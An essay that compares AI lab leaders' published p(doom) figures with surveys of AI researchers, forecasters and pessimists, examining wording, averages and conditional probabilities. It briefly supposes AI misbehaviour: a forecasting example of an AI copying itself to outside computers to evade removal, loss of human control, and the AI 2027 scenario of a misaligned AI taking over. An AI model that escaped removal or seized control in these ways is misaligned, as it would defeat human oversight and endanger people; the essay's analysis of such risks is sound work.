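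People who sort lists by percentage tend to put answers like "not zero" and "big enough to take seriously" at the bottom, below Mann and Musk. There is no basis for this, since risks of 0.001% and 60% are both "not zero". Whether a risk is big enough to take seriously depends on the stakes as well as the probability, and with more than 8 billion lives at stake, even a 0.1% risk amounts to an expected loss of over 8 million.

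Of these phrases, only Altman's "very low" suggests a position in a ranking, but it doesn't establish one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a fixed scale for such words and uses "very unlikely" for anything up to 10%. If Altman's "very low" covers a similar range, his estimate could be 9% or 0.01%, so he could rank above or below Mann.

A comparison with another risk would be more useful than an adjective. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also considers any guess a wild one, but Axios reported that he told people doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". So whatever probability he gives nuclear war, his probability of doom must be well below it.

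### Do incentives shape the figures?

Tim Tyler, who presumably coined "p(doom)", used the term in 2010 to warn that an organization asking for money to save the world may not be the best source for an estimate of the danger. Critics now make the same argument about companies worth far more. Talk of extinction advertises how powerful the product is. It may also help a company recruit researchers who care about safety, and may lead to regulation that large companies can afford and small ones can't. When Evan Hubinger posted his estimate, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, many people took it for a blunder or "fear marketing", according to Axios.

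It would be odd as marketing, because Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which investors would hardly want to hear. Altman gave safety as his reason for not taking OpenAI public in 2026. The big companies' lobbying doesn't fit the regulation explanation very well either, since Hinton complained in 2025 that they were pressing for less regulation. But a company could want stricter rules for its rivals than for itself.

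Incentives can push the figures down too. A chief executive who told customers and courts that the product had a 60% chance of killing them would probably lose the job. Outsiders can't tell which pressure is stronger, so it isn't clear whether to adjust Amodei's 25% or Altman's "very low" up or down.

Even a strong motive to exaggerate doesn't make a warning worthless. Suppose that lab leaders who privately fear a catastrophe warn about it 80% of the time, and that those who don't fear one still do so 40% of the time because it is good for business. A listener who thought there was a 50% chance that a given leader was afraid should raise that to 67% on hearing a warning. The listener would learn nothing only if both groups were equally likely to give the warning.

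Some of these views are also older than the companies they supposedly promote. Amodei wrote a paper on AI safety with Paul Christiano in 2016, as Chivers noted, five years before Anthropic was founded. Musk called AI an existential threat to humanity in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI. This is good evidence that neither man invented the worry to sell his current product, but it doesn't show that the percentages are unbiased, since both men gave them later.

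People who give up their jobs have less to gain. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic while warning that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 is a weaker example than people often make it, because he told Zhao (2025) that he had always planned to retire at 75 and only timed his departure so that he could speak freely. Still, he has had no AI company to promote since, and his range overlaps with Amodei's.

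### Do the estimates rest on anything?

A sincere estimate can still be inaccurate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. People who give these probabilities have no reference class (a large set of similar cases) like insurers have, no theory like the one astronomers use to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, and no track record like that of good political forecasters.

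Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that neither survival nor catastrophe could show a p(doom) of 30% to be wrong, because both are compatible with it. By contrast, the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anybody could check his sums, and if he had doubled the figure, the next year's burials would have exposed the mistake. A good forecasting record doesn't lend much support to a p(doom) either, because superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of forecasting world events, earned it on questions that had many precedents and were settled quickly.

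The essay also uses an argument by Alan Hájek to show that treating the probability as a personal belief doesn't avoid the problem. To assign a credence to a unique event, a person still has to decide what kind of event it is. Extinction caused by AI could be classed as a new technology going wrong, a species dying out, or one kind of intelligence displacing another. Each classification leads to a different probability, and there is no principled way to choose among them.

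Nobody has answered the point about track records. The essay is less convincing when it treats disagreement as proof that the numbers are meaningless. It compares AI researchers, whose estimates run from 0 to 99%, to cardiologists who look at the same scans and can't agree whether a patient's risk of heart failure is 0.1% or 99%. But the cardiologists are all answering one question about one patient, while the AI researchers are answering several different questions, so their estimates would still differ somewhat even if they agreed about everything.

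The essay's warning about tiny probabilities is also less relevant here. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, multiplied by a large enough loss, can seem to outweigh every other problem, which is a good reason to distrust the method. Amodei's and Musk's figures are not tiny, and they would still be grounds for alarm if they were five times too high.

Other critics object to how authoritative an estimate sounds. Gold (2026) argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that when people hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, they assume it is an expert's measurement. Shendruk similarly objected that the number gives "a sense of authority" to an otherwise wild claim. Hubinger did use the word "personally" to mark the estimate as his own view, but readers can easily miss it.

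### Alarmed critics of p(doom)

Some of the people most worried about AI dislike the term as well. Yudkowsky advised against turning vague intuitions into numerical probabilities as early as 2008, because he thinks numbers should come from numbers. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. This question exposes disagreements about what to do, but it still involves probability. Few policies would prevent extinction for certain, so two people can't compare their answers until they agree how small the remaining risk has to be.

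*If Anyone Builds It* calls a single p(doom) "defeatist" because it doesn't distinguish people who think the world can't prevent a catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. Michael Nielsen similarly objects to treating the future as fixed. *If Anyone Builds It* also compares the way people in Silicon Valley swap these numbers to trading baseball cards, and argues that even 5% would justify shutting down the whole field.

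Another critic of the term, who is also worried about AI, thinks people should ask each other what has changed their minds. If a pessimist has gone from 90% to 50% and an optimist from 10% to 8%, the pessimist's odds of catastrophe have fallen by a factor of nine, from 9:1 to 1:1, and the optimist's by a factor of less than 1.3. The pessimist is therefore the better person to ask for good news about AI, although someone who saw only a list of p(doom) figures would choose the optimist.

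Liron Shapira, who asks every guest on his debate show *Doom Debates* for a p(doom), defends the question. He claims only that it yields about one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question. He learns whether a guest is somewhere between 10 and 90% or is very confident one way or the other. He says that more than a third of his guests fall outside that range, and that their opinions on policy often follow from this. In one debate, the physicist Max Tegmark gave more than 90% and the policy analyst Dean Ball less than 0.1%, and this difference explained most of their disagreement.

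Other defenders point out that verbal descriptions of risk are just as vague. A climate scientist and an AI researcher will both call the risk in their field "high", and only a number would show that one of them expects to die from it within twenty years. The critics reply that "high" is obviously vague, whereas two people who both say "40%" may think they agree when they have different outcomes in mind. The critics are right about this, but people can solve the problem by defining the outcome when they give the number.

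Shapira's one bit, which side of a line someone's probability falls on, can be clear even when the outcome is quite ambiguous, but not always. By giving 25%, Amodei shows that he takes some terrible outcome seriously, but his probability of extinction could still be below 1%, on the other side of Shapira's line.

People also disagree about whether planning needs such numbers. Cosmos Institute notes that governments prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one. They fund several approaches at once, prefer cheap, reversible measures, and set thresholds for observable harm. That is sensible, but a government that spends more on pandemics than on asteroids has still judged which is likelier or worse, even if nobody wrote it down. People who plan safety research say they constantly need probabilities, mostly conditional ones, such as the risk of a takeover if a careful company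 has a three-year lead.

### Conditional trees

In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, tested a method that produces more useful questions, called a conditional tree. The tree starts with a distant outcome, in this case human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and branches into nearer events that would change people's estimates of it. The institute's researchers interviewed AI experts and superforecasters to find such events and turned them into questions with a deadline and a definite answer. Superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

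Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 10%, and sees a 20% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself to outside computers and evade removal for a month. The forecaster would raise the extinction estimate to 30% if that happens and lower it to 5% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Finding out whether it happens would move the estimate by an average of 8 percentage points (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5). A question whose two answers led to estimates of 10.5% and 9.5% would move it by only half a point.

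The institute found that its questions for 2030 were on average about nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The comparison involved only eight superforecasters and relied on how much they expected to change their minds, which people may not predict well.

A tree partly meets the demand for estimates that events can correct. In 2030 everyone will know whether the AI system evaded removal, and a forecaster who answers many such questions will build a track record. But the 30% and the 5% will remain as hard to check as any p(doom).

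Lab leaders could answer questions of this kind about their own industry. Amodei, for instance, could estimate how likely the leading companies are to slow down by the end of 2028, and the risk of extinction by 2100 if they do and if they don't. His overall estimate would follow from those three numbers.

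## Can the figures be compared with surveys of AI researchers?

Thousands of AI researchers have also estimated the chance of catastrophe, in surveys whose exact questions are public. Writers often put the results next to the lab leaders' figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, reports that researchers gave a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4%, directly above a list that gives 10–25% for Amodei and 10–30% for Musk. The researchers' question covered more than extinction, and at least half of them answered 5% or less, although on that page Amodei looks slightly more worried than the average researcher.

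### AI Impacts' 2023 survey

The 14.4% comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023, the group tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Of the 18,459 people with a working email address, 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%.

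Each participant saw one of three versions of a question, chosen at random. All of them began "What probability do you put on" and described the outcome as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Only the cause and the deadline varied:

| Version | Cause of the outcome | Deadline | Answers | Mean | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
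| General | "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| 100-year | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

The last column comes from the journal version of the paper, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published under the same title in 2025.

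The answers to the loss-of-control version are too high. A terrorist who kills everyone with a virus designed by an obedient AI counts under the general version but not under this one, so the loss-of-control outcome can't be more likely than the general one. Yet its mean was 3.2 points higher and its median was double. Each researcher saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, but randomly chosen groups of this size should hold nearly the same beliefs. Going by the spread of the answers, chance alone would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. The same thing happened in the 2022 round, when the mean was 20.5% for the loss-of-control version and 15.7% for the general one. Perhaps the words "inability to control" made the outcome feel more likely by giving people a concrete story to imagine.

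Adding a 100-year deadline made less difference. The mean was 1.8 points lower than for the general version, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

AI Impacts also asked every participant to assume that machines will eventually be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst category got a mean of 9% and a median of 5%, but the same people gave about 17% on average when asked only about the catastrophe. The 9% should have been the higher number, because "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction or severe disempowerment, and assuming that such machines arrive can only raise the risk from them. Having to leave room for good outcomes may have lowered the estimates. If so, this matters for Amodei's 25%, which he gave along with a 75%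 chance of things going really well. That format is closer to the five-way question than to the other three.

Wording also affected the timelines. When AI Impacts combined all the answers, the year by which machines had an even chance of being able to do every human task was 2047. For every human occupation it was 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

The largest known effect comes from a different study, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance of extinction. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events such as death by lightning. A researcher's 5% might therefore mean only "very unlikely". AI Impacts doubts this, since someone who believed the chance was one in a million would presumably type 0 or 1, not 5. That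 seems right for the researchers' median, though it doesn't show which format better reflects what people believe.

### Mean and median

The mean is about three times the median in the general and 100-year versions, because most researchers gave low answers and a minority gave very high ones. For example, if ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 3, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70%, their median would be 5% and their mean 15.5%. If the most pessimistic one had not responded, the mean would be 9.4% and the median still 5%.

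The median better represents a typical researcher's opinion. The mean is one way to pool everyone's opinions into a single forecast, and it gives full weight to people who think catastrophe is likely. Amodei's 25% is 1.7 times the mean answer to the 100-year version of the question and five times the median, so a writer can make him look fairly ordinary or very alarmed just by choosing which one to cite.

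Seeing where Amodei's 25% would rank among the answers is more informative. For the general version, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points. The bottom of that range must be between 0 and the median of 5%, so the top is between 19% and 24%, and an answer of 25% would be in the top quarter. The same reasoning gives the same result for the 100-year version. For the loss-of-control version, however, the middle half spanned 29 points, so its top was at least 29%, and 25% would not be in the top quarter. On the five-way question, one participant in ten gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 25% or more. If "extremely bad" means the same thing as "really, really badly", about 270 published AI researchers were at least as pessimistic as Amodei.

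### Forecasts based on death counts

The Forecasting Research Institute defined outcomes more precisely in a tournament it ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and then tried to persuade each other. Lead author Ezra Karger explains in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (*#200*) that a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction included a fall in the population to below 5,000. The latest deadline was 2100.

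*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from all causes combined, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The AI experts' median is uncertain because there were few of them, and Grace and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10%.

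The experts' median forecast was more than three times as high for the death of a tenth of humanity as for the death of nearly everyone, and the superforecasters' was nine times as high. If Amodei's 25% is for disasters on the scale of the tournament's catastrophes, and he sees the same ratio between catastrophe and extinction as the experts, he would put extinction at 7.5%. With the superforecasters' ratio, he would put it at 2.8%, slightly below the median AI expert's forecast.

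Death counts make it easy to tell whether an outcome has happened, but they leave out futures in which people lose control and survive. A later project by the institute defined existential catastrophe by a collapse of the population or the economy. One reader thought this definition covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes they expected. In the rest, they expected the economy to grow enormously and whoever was in power to keep some humans around.

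The organizers also gave the participants a list of seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5%. A critic suspected that the experts had been afraid to stray far from that number, while the superforecasters had resisted it. If the critic is right, the experts' median partly reflects earlier surveys and should not count as independent support for them.

### Who answers

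A low response rate is a problem if worried people are more likely to respond. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reported that some researchers thought AI Impacts' funding might have influenced how it framed the questions. The group had received money from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, who had also funded campaigns about AI's existential risks.

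Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Participants who had hardly thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% too.

This is a good defence of the median but a weaker one of the mean. About 10% of participants said they were particularly interested in the subject. If they gave 60% on average, they alone would contribute 6 percentage points to the mean, and inviting fewer of them would lower it noticeably.

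Grace writes that it isn't clear how much of the participants' probability was for literal extinction. She says there is some evidence that the share was low, partly because several people wrote in about other outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* therefore overstates what the researchers said, perhaps by a lot, when it calls the 14.4% an extinction risk.

Other groups give very different answers to almost the same questions. In AI Impacts' survey, 38% of participants gave at least a 10% chance of "extremely bad" outcomes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that three quarters of the people who signed up to forecast AI progress in 2025 gave more than 10%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among the audience at a public event at Harvard, before the event began, on a question adapted from AI Impacts'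 general version. The organizers had added "unimpeded" in brackets, which may have led people to imagine that nobody would try to prevent the catastrophe. But the audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and two years of AI progress had passed since AI Impacts' survey, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the added word.

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) compared the views of different kinds of experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and got 111 responses. He asked how far they agreed with a series of statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On the claim that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The gap is wide, although only about ten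 participants were safety researchers.

Agreement with a survey statement is hard to turn into a probability. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone who thinks the risk is 3% and keeps hearing 25% could agree with both statements without contradiction.

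### Surveys of safety researchers

Amodei was writing about AI safety years before he ran a company, so AI safety researchers may be a fairer comparison for him than people who publish machine learning papers in general. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, including some at OpenAI and DeepMind. Forty-four responded, including several from OpenAI, but none listed DeepMind as their affiliation.

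Both questions were about the chance that the value of the future will be "drastically less than it could have been". When the stated cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", the median answer was 20% and the mean was about 30%. When it was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended", the median was 30% and the mean was about 40%.

Neither question measures an ordinary p(doom). A note told participants to answer the question about safety research by comparing our future with one in which humanity makes a huge effort, for example by having ten thousand top researchers work on the problem for 200 years. The answers therefore measure how much additional research could help. One participant answered 20% to the safety research question and 90% to the other, reasoning that technical research was necessary but far from enough.

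The outcome was also ambiguous. One participant pointed out that a future could be much better than the present and still fall drastically short of what was possible. Another answered 50% to the question about AI systems, but added that on the most plausible narrow reading the answer would be more like 15%. Reading the same question in two ways changed this participant's answer by more than any difference AI Impacts found between its versions.

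A second survey of people in the field that year asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, without restricting the cause to a lack of research or to AI defying its deployers. As one of its organizers noted, the answers should therefore have been higher than those in Bensinger's survey. They were lower, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Different people may have taken part, and the two surveys asked about slightly different outcomes. Still, the result resembles AI Impacts' finding, where naming loss of control as the cause also went with higher estimates.

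More recently, the organizers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading people in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers in February, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Amodei's number is also 25%, so if he had the same outcome and period in mind, half of this group are at least as worried as he is.

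### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The answers from 2023 are getting old. Participants expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, but by October 2026 OpenAI was releasing collections of AI-produced mathematics. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace described the results as "coming soon".

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their estimates after reading each other's reasons. They considered two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments continue their existing efforts but add nothing specific to AI, so the experts were estimating no-further-effort risk. In the other, organizations and governments put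 pragmatic mitigations in place, so the experts were estimating a kind of residual risk.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by late 2030. With the mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities under business as usual. The chance that at least one of the 24 risks leads to a catastrophe must be at least that high.

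The experts' figure for just five years seems to be almost the same as Amodei's. This is probably because their definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy. The botnet that Amodei warned about in September 2026 could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so it would count as a catastrophe under this definition, but few people would call it doom.

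The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, and its survey of May and June 2026 shows how much the size of the outcome matters. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the same panel's medians are far lower:

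| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes rapid progress as raising the risk about fivefold. That is true of the risk by 2050 and by 2100, but by 2030 the factor is more than twelve. Each estimate assumes a particular pace of progress. If the risk rises steadily with the pace, an expert who gave exactly the median answers must put the overall risk by 2100 between 2% and 10%. Amodei expects powerful AI within a few years, so the row for rapid progress is the better match for him. His 25% is still two and a half times that row's 10% by 2100, although his figure may include dictatorships and losses of control that kill far fewer people.

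Individual lab employees have given much higher estimates. According to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who agreed with him, but saw a 50% chance of such measures and thought they would cut the risk to 10%, would put the overall risk at 40%. Figures like these can't replace a poll of lab staff, because the employees who speak out may well be the most worried.

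### Amodei's 25% next to the survey questions

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | not stated | not stated | 25% |
| AI Impacts 2023, general | extinction or equally severe, permanent disempowerment | no limit | none | mean 16.2%, median 5% |
| AI Impacts 2023, loss of control | the same, because humans can't control AI | no limit | none | mean 19.4%, median 10% |
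| AI Impacts 2023, 100-year | as in the general version | 100 years | none | mean 14.4%, median 5% |
| AI Impacts 2023, five-way | "extremely bad", such as extinction | long run | machines can do every task better and more cheaply | mean 9%, median 5% |
| Tournament 2022, AI experts | extinction caused by AI | by 2100 | none | median 3% |
| Tournament 2022, superforecasters | extinction caused by AI | by 2100 | none | median 0.38% |
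| Bensinger 2021, research | future drastically worse for lack of safety research | no limit | none | mean about 30%, median 20% |
| Bensinger 2021, intentions | future drastically worse because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | no limit | none | mean about 40%, median 30% |
| Summit 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment | before 2100 | none | mean 34%, median 25% |
| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | five years | no new measures against AI risks | mean 21.5% |
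| Expert panel 2026 | AI-related death of over 10% of people within five years | by 2100 | slow or rapid progress | median 2% or 10% |

No survey question has the same outcome, period and condition as Amodei's statement, because he left all three open. The closest for its outcome is probably AI Impacts' five-way question. But the 100-year version is the one that people usually quote, so it makes sense to ask what he would have answered to that. Several differences would change his figure:

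| If his 25% | his answer to the 100-year version would be |
|---|---|
| includes disasters from which humanity recovers | lower |
| assumes that nobody does more about safety | lower |
| assumes that AGI is built | slightly lower, since he thinks it is near |
| covers much less than 100 years | higher |
| covers only literal extinction | higher, because disempowerment counts too |

More of these lower his answer than raise it, but their sizes are unknown. If 10 of his 25 points are for extinction or severe disempowerment, and he was assuming no further effort to reduce the risk but expects people to cut it by a third, his answer would be about 7%. If instead the whole 25% is for those outcomes within ten years, and the risk is 1% in each later decade, his answer would be about 31%.

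His answer would have to be at least 42% lower than his published figure to fall below the researchers' mean of 14.4%, and 80% lower to reach their median of 5%. An 80% reduction is large but not absurd. If 20 of his 25 percentage points are for disasters from which humanity recovers, he could sincerely tell a journalist "25%" and AI Impacts "5%".

The dates matter too, since researchers may have become more worried after 2023. Amodei's earlier range of 10 to 25% avoids this problem because he gave it on 6 October 2023, while the survey was open. The range's midpoint, 17.5%, is close to the mean of 16.2% for the general version and far above its median. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the range with his own description of the outcome. Just before that, it cites AI Impacts' finding that 38% of researchers gave at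 least a 10% chance of "extremely bad" outcomes, and it states the condition attached to the 38%. This pairing is fairer than the one in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, though readers still have to notice that Amodei's range is a probability and the 38% is a share of researchers.

### Are leaders more worried than researchers?

The evidence doesn't support this claim. Amodei's estimate alone isn't enough to establish it, because one person's estimate can be far from a group's average without being unusual. The standard deviation of the answers to the 100-year version was 22 points, so his 25% is less than half a standard deviation above the mean. If one researcher in ten gives 25% or more, as on the five-way question, there is a 27% chance that at least one of three researchers picked at random will.

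Three current lab leaders have given a usable number in recent years. If we take the middle of each range, the figures are 25% for Amodei, 15% for Musk and 5% for Mann. Their mean and median are both 15%, which is about the same as the researchers' mean but three times the researchers' usual median. Whether the leaders seem more pessimistic than the researchers therefore depends on which average one uses. This would be true even if all three leaders meant the same outcome, which they almost certainly didn't.

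It also leaves out everyone who refused to give a number. If Altman's "very low" meant 1%, including him would lower the leaders' mean to 11.5%, below the researchers' mean in all three versions. The leaders' median would be 10%, the same as the researchers' median in the loss-of-control version. Musk would raise the leaders' mean if he counted the loss of control he expects as severe disempowerment.

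The evidence better supports the narrower claim that Amodei has published a higher number than most AI researchers gave in 2023. This is true for all four of AI Impacts' questions. He may well be more worried than the typical person who publishes machine learning papers, but he looks about average compared with people who study AI risk for a living.

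## Can the figures be compared with pessimists' estimates?

The best-known pessimistic claim about AI has no percentage in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, summarize it in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their full claim, which Lawfare quotes, is that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" if the builders of a superintelligence use "anything remotely like current techniques" and rely on "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI".

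Amodei's statement from September 2025 is almost the reverse. It has a probability, but no definite outcome and no condition.

### What the high estimates refer to

Soares has attached different conditions to the claim on different occasions. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host asked him whether superhuman AI would kill us all if we built it. His answer kept the conditions about methods and understanding, and added "anytime soon". At a conference in Washington, he instead supposed that we get superhuman AIs "pursuing ends nobody wanted". In that case, he said, the "default outcome" is that literally everybody dies, according to Briefly's *Is humanity on a collision course with AI?*

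The Washington version is much easier to agree with because it leaves out the book's claim that present methods will produce an AI that pursues ends nobody wanted. Someone who sees a 5% chance that superintelligence will pursue such ends can accept the Washington version completely and still put the risk of extinction at about 5%.

The book's claim has no deadline either. Its authors think superintelligence could be two or five years away and would be surprised if it took more than 20, according to BroBible's *Scientists Warn ‘Everyone, Everywhere’ Will Die Once Artificial Superintelligence Is Developed*. So they presumably have the next few decades in mind. BroBible also reports that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. Unlike that prediction, the new claim can't be refuted by a date passing, because it applies only once somebody builds superintelligence.

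Lists of p(doom) figures put Yudkowsky at more than 95%, with no date, period or condition. The figure makes more sense as an estimate of what happens if nobody changes course than as an unconditional estimate of death by superintelligence. For the unconditional estimate, he would have to be more than 95% sure that somebody will build superintelligence. That is possible, but it fits poorly with the summary of his book, which BroBible quotes as saying "it's not too late to change course".

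Geoffrey Irving's 50% estimate, from October 2026, is conditional on somebody creating superintelligence, by any method. A superintelligence built after twenty years of successful safety research would fall under his estimate, but not under Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, which assumes present methods. In practice the difference may be small, because Irving said in an interview that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, though he said it might also take 10 to 20. He thinks the companies' plans for controlling it could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. If he were 90% sure that somebody will build it, his unconditional estimate would be about 45%, plus whatever risk he sees from weaker systems.

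Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, gave his estimate of 70 to 80% on a podcast in April 2025. People quote the figure without saying what outcome it refers to, what period it covers or what conditions it assumes. He was there to discuss *AI 2027*, his group's month-by-month scenario of AI taking over its own development, so he evidently thought the danger could come soon. In one of the scenario's two endings, a misaligned AI system takes over the world. In the other, the AI stays loyal to a small committee, which ends up with enormous power. His figure would be easier to interpret if we knew whether he counts rule by such a committee as doom.

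Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, gives the highest estimates. Axios reported 99.99%, and other sources report figures from 99.9% to 99.999999%. The lowest figure leaves humanity a 1 in 1,000 chance, while the highest leaves it a chance 100,000 times smaller, or 1 in 100 million. The estimates are for the next hundred years, but they come without a stated outcome or condition.

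Yampolskiy's numbers are hard to believe as unconditional estimates, even for someone certain that superintelligence would be fatal. A treaty, a nuclear war or a technical dead end could keep anyone from building it for a century. To reach 99.99%, he would have to put the total chance of such obstacles at no more than 1 in 10,000. He probably assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, but this can't be confirmed from the numbers alone.

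| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | none; "will die" | everyone dies | not stated | superintelligence, built with roughly present techniques and understanding |
| Yudkowsky | over 95% | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Irving | 50% | not stated | not stated | superintelligence, built by any method |
| Kokotajlo | 70–80% | not stated | not stated | not stated |
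| Yampolskiy | 99.9% or more | not stated | 100 years | not stated |

### How much of the gap could be wording?

To compare Amodei's 25% with the claim in the book, we need his probability of catastrophe on the book's condition. Let C be a catastrophe of the kind he counts. Let S be the event that somebody builds superintelligence with roughly present techniques and understanding, and let q be his probability of S. Then

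25% = q × P(C | S) + (1 − q) × P(C | not S).

The last term can't be negative, so

P(C | S) ≤ 25% ÷ q.

P(C | S) reaches this limit only if every catastrophe he counts involves S. The table shows the limit for several values of q. The third column gives the limit if only 10 of the 25 percentage points are for everyone dying. The last column shows how much of the 70-point gap between 25% and 95% disappears if the leader also assumes S. The 95% is Yudkowsky's figure in the lists, used here as the probability for the book's claim.

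| q | Risk of catastrophe given S, at most | Risk of everyone dying given S, at most | Share of the gap that the condition can explain, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 10% | none |
| 90% | 28% | 11% | 4% |
| 75% | 33% | 13% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 36% |
| 25% | 100% | 40% | all |

Yudkowsky and Soares count only the death of everyone, while Amodei's 25% almost certainly includes disasters that people survive. Excluding those disasters lowers his figure and widens the gap, which is the opposite of what adjusting for the condition does. With q at 90%, a leader whose figure appears to be 25% against Yudkowsky's 95% is really at 11% or less.

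These results assume that the 25% is an all-things-considered estimate. If it already supposes that somebody builds superintelligence, q becomes the chance that they do so with present methods. The results also assume that both sides mean the same thing by superintelligence and use the same period. If Amodei's 25% covers only the next five years, and he sees a 50% chance of S in that time, the limit is 50% and applies only to catastrophes within those five years. He could believe that most of the danger comes later, and be much closer to Yudkowsky than he appears from the two published figures.

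We can also turn the formula round and ask how low q has to be before a leader with a total of 25% could agree with each pessimist:

- to agree with Yudkowsky's 95%, q can be at most 26%;
- to agree with Kokotajlo's 70 to 80%, if he was supposing S, q can be at most 31 to 36%;
- to agree with Irving's 50%, the chance that anyone builds superintelligence by any method can be at most 50%.

A leader who expects superintelligence soon, and by present methods, is far above all of these limits. Most of that leader's gap with Yudkowsky must be real disagreement about how hard superintelligence is to control, or about what it would do uncontrolled. For a leader who expects methods to improve a great deal first, q could be 25% or less, and that leader and Yudkowsky might not disagree about present methods at all.

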